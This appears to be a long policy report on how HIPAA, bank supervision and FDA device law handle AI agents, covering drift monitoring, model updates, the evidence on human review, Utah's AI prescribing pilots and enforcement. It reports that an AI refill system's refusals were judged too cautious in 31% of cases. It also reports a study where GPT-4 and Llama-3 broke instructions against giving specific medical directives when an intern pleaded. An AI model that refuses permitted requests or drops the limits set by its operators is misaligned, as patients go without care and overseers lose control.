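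The FDA is also considering monitoring for *drift*, a gradual change in how well a product performs. A drift alarm needs careful calibration. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose that banks compare an agent's recent written reasoning with a baseline from its validation. In their simulation, the baseline was an average of 500 samples and the recent average used 100. One common way to set the alarm is to split the 500 into halves and see how much the halves differ by chance. But an average of 100 samples is noisier than an average of 250:

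- variation between the two halves: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008
- variation in actual use: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

With the alarm set this way, about 90% of the highest-risk agents triggered it even though they had not changed. Staff who receive that many false alarms will soon ignore them. Matching the sample sizes solved the problem in the simulation, which used artificial data and no real language model.

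Makers may want to use a language model as a judge, doing some of this checking by marking the product's answers. The FDA recognises that the judge would itself need evaluating. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation threshold for AI judges, and that the discussion paper doesn't specify what evidence a maker needs for a change that a judge selected. If a maker tries 20 prompts and keeps the one its judge scores highest, that prompt may produce the best medical advice or only the advice the judge is biased towards. The paper recommends an independent clinical evaluation of the change, which is sensible because the judge's own scores can't reveal its bias.

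### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The discussion paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards.

Innolitics, which has lobbied for this trade since 2024, argues that a study before sale measures one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch. It adds that such a study can bankrupt a small company before the product earns anything, and that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The firm's clients would benefit from cheaper approval, but its first point is still strong. Doctors would learn little about the product they can buy from a two-year trial of a model that the supplier retires after one year.

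The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. Its TEMPO pilot exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

The main objection to the trade is that patients suffer failures before monitoring detects them. Suppose clinicians review a random 1% of an agent's conversations and recognise every dangerous answer they read. On average, the first one they see will be the hundredth that the agent has given. This is true however often the agent fails, although rarer failures take longer to reach that number. Complaints may reveal an obvious fault sooner, but a slightly wrong insulin dose could easily go unnoticed until a reviewer happened to read that conversation.

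Someone also has to do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that current reporting tools don't adequately account for bias, invented answers and drift, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA Adopt Risk-Based Oversight AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomes the FDA's interest in monitoring. Owens considers vendors responsible for keeping their products working well, but told MedTech Dive that they don't always do so.

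Lenz raises legal and practical doubts. Under the FDA's quality rules, a design change after release triggers new verification, so a product that drifts without a distinct design change might not be verified again. The FDA may need new legal powers to require continuous checks. It has also offered a version of this trade before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to follow through.

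Replacing some of the testing before sale with monitoring afterwards makes most sense where a wrong answer does little harm and the maker can withdraw the product quickly. An AI that gives advice on treating poison ivy would qualify. An agent that changes insulin doses by itself would not, because it might cause a hundred overdoses before anyone discovered a fault. Makers of such products could still use monitoring in addition to thorough tests before sale.

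### The Foundation Model Device Master File

A device maker can't give the FDA information that its supplier keeps secret. To solve this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File*, which the model's developer would submit to the agency in confidence. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own application without reading it.

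Drug regulation already works this way. A gel capsule maker that doesn't want to reveal its ingredients to the drug companies it supplies can file them with the FDA instead, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive. The FDA ordinarily reads such a filing, called a drug master file, only when it reviews an application that refers to it (Chen, Leiser and Dworkin, 2025, *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models*).

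For a foundation model, the file could describe the model's architecture, where its training data came from, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of patients and its safety filters. It could also include a commitment to give notice of updates. Several device makers could rely on one file, so the FDA would not have to review the same model repeatedly.

The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. A model's safety depends on the product around it, and a developer could describe its model fully without knowing how an insulin app uses it. As Hall Render explains, the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective. The file is also less useful to the device maker if its contents are kept secret. If the developer tells only the FDA that its model often confuses two units of measurement, the device maker may never think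 to test for that error.

Developers may not bother to file. Innolitics quotes the FDA on their "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are a small part of the market for a general-purpose model, and a promise to announce updates would restrict how the developer runs the rest of its business. Innolitics thinks a developer could use a file to attract medical customers. That is plausible if device makers begin to choose suppliers that have filed, but a developer with plenty of other customers could easily do without medical ones.

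### One update under three regimes

Suppose the hospital's insulin agent, an insulin app for patients and the bank's payment-plan agent all use the same foundation model, and the supplier updates it overnight.

The app's maker is responsible for the finished device. Its contract with the model supplier may entitle it to advance notice of a change or to keep the old version for a while, and either would let it repeat its tests before switching. Otherwise it may learn of the change from its patients. Device law does not directly require the supplier to warn the app's maker, because the supplier sells a general-purpose model and claims no medical purpose for it.

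The bank has a similar problem, because the vendor's evidence and the extra tests that the 2011 guidance recommended apply only to the version tested. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that the bank automatically check the supplier's version number, suspend the agent as soon as the number changes, and reinstate it only after a full new validation. In their simulated bank of 17 agents, suspending an agent also stopped those that depended on its output, so one agent's failure blocked six others.

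Suspending the agent until each new model version has been validated would be safe, but if the supplier updates its model every month and validation takes a week, the agent would be out of service for nearly a quarter of the time. Keeping the old version running during the tests would be better, but this is possible only if the supplier agrees. The supplier could also change the model without changing its version number, so the bank would need to test the agent's behaviour as well as check the number.

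The Bank Service Company Act lets federal bank agencies examine certain services that outside firms perform for banks. It is less clear whether this includes a general-purpose model, and a supplier does not have to delay an update just because the agencies can inspect it.

HIPAA's binding duties reach further down the supply chain than those of the other two regimes. A developer that receives patient records from the hospital's supplier is a business associate too, and since 2013 business associates have been directly liable to HHS for certain breaches. But these duties concern data, so an update that makes the agent worse at calculating insulin doses does not trigger them. The Security Rule requires organisations to re-evaluate their safeguards after operational changes, but only to check that patient information is still secure.

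If the hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer never receives patient records and so has no HIPAA duties towards the hospital.

| | HIPAA | Bank supervision | Medical device law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties passed to suppliers | Data protection, by contract and partly by law | Whatever the bank negotiates | Mostly whatever the device maker negotiates |
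| Information passed back about the model | Reports of breaches and misuse, but nothing on accuracy | Test evidence, if the vendor will share it | The same, and perhaps a confidential file for the FDA |
| Who answers to the regulator | The hospital, and each business associate for its own breaches | Mainly the bank | The maker of the finished device |
| Where the chain stops | At a developer that never handles patient information | Usually at the bank, unless the agencies examine the supplier | At the device maker, unless the developer makes a device itself |

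In all three regimes, advance notice of a model update depends mainly on the customer's contract with the supplier. A large bank may be able to insist on several months' notice and continued access to the old model. A small clinic or a start-up with one insulin app will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

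## Does human review work as a safeguard?

A clinic that can't delay a supplier's update, or afford to retest the new model, can still ask a doctor to check each answer. Regulators also rely on human review. Device law excludes some decision support software because a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Morrison Foerster explains that under the OCC's framework, a bank may set the level of human involvement based on a decision's possible consequences, how easily the bank can reverse it, the number of decisions, and the agent's autonomy.

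Human review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer has time to look at the case, information from a source other than the AI, the skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to overrule the AI. The reviewer must also disagree with the AI often enough to affect outcomes. If a doctor approves every insulin dose the agent suggests, the review adds a short delay but doesn't change any patient's dose.

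### Doctors who see wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing one from CORA, a language model system that searches medical texts and cites what it finds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

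In 48 of those decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them, or 65%. Doctors did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they rated none of CORA's citations as supporting its wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they rated at least one as supporting it.

These numbers are small, and a wrong answer with apparently good sources may have been more plausible even without them. The result still casts doubt on the decision-support exclusion, because showing sources is the obvious way to let a doctor review the basis for a recommendation. The study also made wrong answers easier to resist than they would be in most hospitals, since the doctors committed to an answer before seeing CORA's. A doctor who approves insulin doses on a screen usually sees the agent's number first.

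An experiment with mammograms produced a larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

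Over-reliance was much rarer in a randomised lung pathology trial, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers found only 12 of these in which a pathologist did worse by adopting its wrong answer. Readers in both studies had the original images, so access to independent information doesn't explain the difference. The mammography experiment was designed to win the readers' trust and then mislead them, and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate.

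Explanations from the software don't reliably keep reviewers from being misled by bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Explanations don't always help when the advice is good, either. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, a standard answer from a language model raised doctors' accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

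The doctor can also influence the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that when a clinician types in a suspected diagnosis, a model may repeat it as though it came from independent analysis. The doctor then mistakes this repetition for a second opinion.

### Does a doctor improve on the software?

AI often helps people who know less. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to work with or without a language model. Students with the model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

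These studies compare people with AI against people without it. To judge human review as a safeguard, a hospital needs to compare the AI plus a reviewer with the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who used only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group, so the doctors with access to it did worse than the model alone and made little use of what it could do.

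*AI Consilium* reports a similar pattern in two later randomised trials. In one, doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone. In the other, published in 2026, Everett and colleagues tested the AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

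Review can still be useful. A doctor who slightly lowers the average score might catch the one insulin dose in a thousand that would have killed somebody, and a trial with a few dozen written cases can't measure that. But a hospital shouldn't assume that adding a doctor always makes a good system safer.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch AI errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. Experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain some of the fall. The AI also marked images rather than writing text, so the result may not apply to people who review written output. If the effect is real, a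 hospital that relies on its doctors to catch AI errors would need to give them regular practice without AI.

There is less evidence about bank staff. Green and Chen (2019) asked paid online participants to predict loan defaults with help from a statistical score, and found that participants could not reliably judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were. Loan officers have more training, but that isn't enough if reviewers lack influence. In 2012, JPMorgan's reviewers noticed the error-prone spreadsheets but approved the risk model anyway.

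### Two thousand decisions a day

Suppose the bank's payment-plan agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and the bank wants a person to spend 30 seconds on each. That would take 16.7 hours, more than two working days for one employee. Thirty seconds is barely enough to read the customer's message, let alone open the account and check the terms.

The alternative is to review fewer decisions more carefully. Suppose one employee spends seven hours reviewing 140 decisions, at three minutes each. The bank's software picks the 100 that look riskiest, such as those involving large debts or customers who mention illness, and chooses the other 40 at random. Assume that 1% of all decisions are wrong, that half the wrong ones are among the riskiest 100, and that a reviewer notices 30% of errors in 30 seconds and 80% in three minutes. These rates are guesses, though 30% is close to how often the doctors in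 Chanda's study resisted wrong advice that seemed well supported.

| | Every decision | Risk-based sample |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions read per day | 2,000 | 140 |
| Time for each | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Staff time | 16.7 hours | 7 hours |
| Errors among the decisions read | 20 | About 10 |
| Errors noticed | 6 | About 8 |

The sample catches more errors in less than half the time, but only because the software is good at picking risky cases. If the riskiest 100 contained less than about 36% of the errors, reading everything quickly would catch more. The 40 random decisions let the bank check how well the software picks. Over 20 working days they add up to 800, which would include about four errors that the risk ranking had missed and that the bank would never see if it reviewed only the flagged cases.

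Under the risk-based sample, 1,860 decisions a day take effect without anyone reading them. This is acceptable for a payment plan that the bank can correct next week, but not for an insulin dose. High volume makes the problem worse because it exposes more people to any fault and leaves less time to check each case.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults. It belongs to the state's *regulatory sandbox*, a programme that temporarily relaxes state rules for one company's product. Reviewers check less as the pilot goes on, in three stages:

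| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reads every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reads at least 10% each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The patient numbers come from the company's announcement, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The description of the reviews matches the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them differently, with one physician at first, daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third.

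To move to the next stage, Nolla must do more than treat enough patients. ABC News reports that the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, and that each advance requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing everything.

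Much of the pilot's safety comes from limits on what the AI can do. It chooses from an approved list of creams and other topical treatments, and can't prescribe pills. It must turn away patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected, or escalate their cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test uses where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The OCC takes a similar approach to ranking risk.

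### What 600 patients can show

Nolla could pass the 95% test with a fairly unreliable system. If physicians would disagree with 7% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, there is about a 29% chance that they would disagree with five or fewer in a sample of 100, which would let it advance. If they disagree with exactly five, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%.

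The evidence on serious harm is weaker still. Even if 500 prescriptions contained no harmful errors, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at 6 in 1,000. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 55% chance of seeing none among the first 600 patients. This uncertainty may be tolerable for mild acne treatments.

In the third stage, how soon physicians see an error depends on how many prescriptions the service handles. With 2,000 a month, a 10% sample would contain 200. A harmful error that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions would happen about twice a month, but the sample would include at least one of these errors in only about 18% of months. Physicians would need five or six months on average to see one, and they would still have to recognise it. Patients' reports of side effects might reveal the problem sooner.

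These calculations assume that the physicians notice mistakes. If each of the two physicians in the first stage independently caught 65% of mistakes, together they would catch 88%. But both start from the AI's prescription, so both could miss the same convincing mistake. Utah could test for this by having physicians prescribe for some patients before they see the AI's choice. Without that test, 95% agreement could mean either that the AI is usually right or that the physicians usually defer to it.

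The pilot also separates the reviewer from the person who takes responsibility. Every prescription is issued under a physician's licence, but in the third stage that physician may have left up to nine in ten of them unread. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

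### Results from an earlier pilot

Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* (2026), that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, is a better source of results from patients in a Utah pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, when physicians still reviewed every case.

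The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it, the figure rises to 97%. The second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, so this step could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer check would also send some approved cases to a second physician. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

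Physicians also judged that 31% of the AI's refusals were too cautious. The company says it can tune the system to approve more. That would save some patients an unnecessary wait, but the earlier agreement figures would then describe an older version of the system.

About three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, saying it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. The state kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board.

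Academic critics have mostly questioned the legal arrangements and the choice of drugs. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. The state replies that patients keep all their usual legal remedies. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook". Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes concerns about drugs that need frequent dose changes, and about whether federal law requires the FDA to review the software first. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, as law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology about the Nolla pilot.

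Utah has since corrected one weakness in the number of renewals required. Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 renewals in total, an average of little more than one for each of the roughly 190 drugs. Under the amended agreement, each group of drugs needs 250 renewals of its own before the AI can renew drugs in that group without prior approval. If reviewers find no harmful errors in a group, the upper limit on its rate of harmful errors is about 1.2%.

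## What happens when the rules are broken, and which systems do they not reach?

In all three regimes, organisations are responsible for their software. If an AI agent suggests a wrong insulin dose and a doctor misses the error, nobody can fine the agent. The possible sanctions against organisations range from a private letter to a court order.

### HIPAA's fines and their caps

The Office for Civil Rights bases a HIPAA fine on how blameworthy the organisation was. The table shows the amounts set under a 2009 law, with yearly caps that HHS adopted as enforcement policy in 2019. Inflation adjustments have since raised all of these amounts and caps by more than 40%.

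| Culpability | Fine per violation | Yearly cap for the same provision |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation could not reasonably have known | $100 to $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,000 to $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $10,000 to $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected in time | $50,000 or more | $1.5 million |

The caps matter for AI agents because software can repeat a mistake thousands of times. Suppose the hospital's billing agent sends insurers the full charts of 5,000 patients, and the office finds reasonable cause and counts one violation per patient. At $1,000 each, the fine would be $5 million, but the cap limits it to $100,000, which the hospital reaches with the hundredth patient. The office could fine the hospital more by citing several provisions or by showing that it had ignored warnings.

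Most cases end without a fine. The organisation fixes the problem voluntarily, or it pays a settlement and follows a *corrective action plan*, usually reporting to the office for two or three years. The largest settlement came in 2018, when the insurer Anthem paid $16 million, or about 20 cents per person affected, after hackers stole the records of nearly 79 million people.

A fine can also fail in court if the rule is loosely worded. HHS fined MD Anderson, a Texas cancer centre, $4.3 million after the theft of a laptop and the loss of two memory sticks, none of them encrypted. A federal appeals court overturned the fine in 2021, partly because the Security Rule requires "a mechanism" to encrypt patient information and MD Anderson had one, even though some staff hadn't used it. A hospital whose AI agent bypassed its access controls might try the same defence.

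### Orders to banks and letters to device makers

A bank examiner who finds a serious problem usually issues a *matter requiring attention* (MRA), a confidential criticism that the bank's board must address. If that isn't enough, section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets the agencies order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it for each day the practice continues, or end its deposit insurance. After the $6 billion London Whale loss, four US and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million in 2013, of which $300 million went to the OCC.

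The FDA often begins by demanding a correction in a public *warning letter*, which carries no fine. The agency generally has to go to court for anything stronger, such as seizing products or stopping their sale. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, though the FDA can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm or death. It can also decide not to enforce the rules against a whole category of low-risk products, a policy known as *enforcement discretion*.

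In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP called it a wellness feature, but the FDA said that blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing disease, so the feature needed authorisation. Six months later the agency widened its wellness policy to include some blood pressure estimates.

### Cases about generative AI

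No published penalty under any of the three regimes appears to have been imposed because of generative AI or an agent. Bank examinations are confidential, so examiners may have criticised banks' agents without outsiders knowing. The closest cases come from other areas of law.

Pieces Technologies sold Texas hospitals generative AI that summarised patients' charts, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy claims were probably false, and settled with it in September 2024 under consumer protection law. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain its accuracy figures and warn customers of known risks. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 representative summaries without a severe error to support a claimed rate below 1 in 100,000.

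The nearest case in lending involves a predictive model. Earnest, a student lender, paid Massachusetts $2.5 million in 2025 to settle allegations that it had, among other things, failed to test its AI underwriting for unfair outcomes.

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot, which had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded the customer about C$800. The ruling doesn't bind American courts, and the chatbot may not have been generative, but a US bank would probably do no better with the same argument.

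An organisation may also have trouble passing the cost on to its vendor or insurer. The critical American Banker column says vendors commonly cap their liability at 12 months of fees, and that since January 2026 insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Under such a cap, a clinic that pays $20,000 a year for an agent that causes a $2 million injury could recover at most 1% of the loss from the vendor.

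### Was the bank guidance binding?

SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, was never law, but it firmly directed "all banks" to make their policies consistent with its principles, and the OCC had a handbook for examining them. The law firm Hunton's article *If It Walks Like a Duck* objected that agencies treated bank guidance in general as if it had the force of regulation, although it had not gone through the public comment or cost-benefit analysis that rules require.

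A senator asked GAO, Congress's audit office, whether SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (GAO, 2019) concluded that it was, because the guidance was an agency statement that applied to the future and set out policy. The Act's exception for internal procedures did not apply because the guidance had a substantial effect on how banks ran their business.

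GAO called SR 11-7 non-binding, and said only that this made no difference under the Congressional Review Act. The American Banker column therefore overstates GAO's opinion by describing it as a finding that the guidance carried "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label". Brannon and Carey (2024) explain in *The Congressional Review Act* that such an opinion in practice lets Congress use the Act's procedures to vote on overturning the document. An opinion from GAO does not give examiners power to punish a bank.

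The 2026 text, SR 26-2, removes the ambiguity by ruling out supervisory criticism for non-compliance. The OCC withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk at the same time. To act against a bank for leaving a model unvalidated, an examiner would now have to show that the omission broke a law or was an unsafe or unsound practice.

The FDA's guidance isn't binding either, but device makers tend to follow it because they need the agency's permission to sell. Agencies can lose in court if their guidance goes beyond the law. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down part of HHS's guidance on website trackers, ruling that it went beyond HIPAA's definition of health information.

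### The 2026 limits on examiners

Four months after SR 26-2, the agencies also narrowed the power that the guidance had left in reserve. OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) is a binding rule that sets two thresholds:

- An *unsafe or unsound practice* must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also be likely to do material harm to the bank's finances or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk, or have already done the bank such harm.
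- For an MRA, examiners need only a reasonable expectation of such harm under foreseeable conditions. They can also issue one for an actual violation of banking law.

The rule took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The OCC published its AI framework for examiners two days later. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

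Many of an agent's faults would not meet these thresholds. Suppose the payment-plan agent wrongly waives fifty $30 fees a month. The bank loses $18,000 a year, which is trivial for a bank with $50 billion in assets, so an examiner couldn't issue an MRA on financial grounds. If the agent instead offers older customers worse terms, the bank may even profit.

Age discrimination in lending violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the agencies count as a banking law. But at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, the agencies will not issue MRAs for violations of federal consumer finance law, because Congress gave the job of policing them to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An examiner who found the problem at this bank would have to leave it to the Bureau, which the Trump administration has tried to shrink.

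Weak procedures are even harder to criticise. The OCC's framework encourages examiners to ask whether a bank can list its agents and reconstruct their decisions. If the bank can't, but no material financial harm is expected, the examiner may offer only a "supervisory observation", which is a suggestion. Departing from the agencies' safety and soundness guidelines isn't a violation of law.

### Flexibility or teeth?

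The agencies want examiners to put material financial risks ahead of policies, process and documentation. One commenter told them that a high percentage of examiners' findings concerned non-financial risks and that bank staff were spending increasing time on them. Another said that MRAs had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private supervision, one bank at a time. The second complaint is serious because a bank can't easily contest a requirement that appears only in a confidential letter. The OCC (2026) has published its manual on MRAs for the first time. The American Action Forum, a policy institute that sees the rule as a check on overreach by examiners, warns that little may change unless supervisors change their habits.

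Five Democratic senators had asked the agencies in February to withdraw the proposal. In their letter, summarised in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Reed, Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Blumenthal Call On OCC and FDIC* (2026), they objected that examiners would have to show that harm was likely, not just plausible. They also objected that the proposal did not make clear how much harm was "material", and that it restricted MRAs even though they aren't enforcement actions.

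The senators' legal objection was that Congress had written such qualifiers into other parts of section 8 but not this one. The statute partly supports them, since it requires likely harm for a temporary order to stop a practice but does not mention likelihood for an ordinary order. A definition that courts have used since the 1960s also refers to a practice's "possible consequences". The agencies answer that Congress left the term undefined and entrusted it to their expertise.

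They also say the MRA standard could have caught the weaknesses that led to Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023, because a sharp rise in interest rates was foreseeable the year before. That is plausible for a risk that examiners can measure from a balance sheet. Poor control of an agent is more like JPMorgan's error-prone spreadsheets, which looked like a paperwork problem until the bank lost money. Some commenters argued that policies and procedures can give early warning of financial trouble, but the agencies said this did not match their experience. JPMorgan is one case against the agencies' view, though it doesn't show how often weak procedures cause no losses.

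For AI, the argument for flexibility is strongest on testing methods, because nobody yet knows the best way to validate an agent. It is much weaker on basic records, because a bank that can't list the agents it runs has no good way to estimate how much harm they might do, which the examiner must estimate under the new standard.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's top Democrat, has asked regulators to scrap the new limits on examiners' criticism because of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. In a June letter quoted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she also said that Anthropic's Mythos model had intensified cyber threats and called for stronger rules on bank supervision and outside vendors. She is expected to chair the committee after the midterm elections, according to PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking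 as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026). The committee can question the regulators in public, but President Trump could veto a bill to reverse the rule.

### Consumer chatbots and wellness features

The patient with diabetes could skip the hospital's agent and ask a consumer chatbot about insulin. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which explains test results and helps people prepare for appointments, using health records they upload. As with other apps that patients choose for themselves, HIPAA doesn't protect the copy of a record that OpenAI receives this way.

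OpenAI states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", which is meant to keep it outside device law. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), two student authors argue that launching a health chatbot without barriers to diagnosis shows an intent to diagnose, whatever the disclaimer. Their argument is reasonable for a product that has "Health" in its name and reads medical records, but it would make nearly all general models devices if it applied to every one that fails to refuse a medical question. In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025), Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues similarly argue that language models that act like therapists should be treated as medical devices.

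A wellness claim can also cover just one part of a medical product. In 2024 Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to turn the wearer's readings into personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature needed no premarket submission, MedTech Dive reports. The FDA therefore reviewed the sensor, which is a medical device, but not the software that generates the recommendations.

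ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. ECRI's experts based the ranking on their judgement rather than on a count of injuries.

### Device-like advice from general models

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep a general model from acting as a medical device. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as decision support in a doctor's office. They also told the models that the FDA had not authorised the tool, so it could only support a professional's judgement and must not give specific directives, especially in an emergency.

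The researchers then sent each model three requests: one about preventive care, one about an emergency such as a stroke or an overdose, and one from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. They used five medical scenarios and ran each five times, so every percentage below comes from 25 answers. They repeated the whole test with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions.

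| Request | GPT-4, device-like answers | Llama-3, device-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, with or without examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, without examples | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with examples | 68% | 76% |

The examples made no difference to the overall emergency results, and Llama-3 did what the intern asked more often with them than without. The samples are small, and five runs of one scenario aren't independent tests. The models date from 2024, and current ones may follow such instructions better. The researchers measured the answers against the FDA's 2022 guidance. The agency loosened that guidance in 2026, so it might now classify some of the answers differently.

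"Device-like" advice can be correct. Telling a bystander to call an ambulance and give naloxone for an opioid overdose counts as a specific directive, and if a model withheld it to stay outside device law, the person could die. Weissman and colleagues describe all the suggestions as clinically appropriate, but their table lists "give aspirin" as Llama-3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin isn't standard first aid for any of these, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

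They conclude that regulators may need a new route to market for general decision support. They mention a proposal to assess the company instead of each product, but note that this would give uncertain guarantees of safety.

### Designing around the boundary

The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools in medical technology are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies concentrate on administrative tools while they wait for the FDA to explain what it wants. Some of this is good, because software that only schedules appointments is safer than software that prescribes. But a company can also change a product's legal status while hardly changing what the product does.

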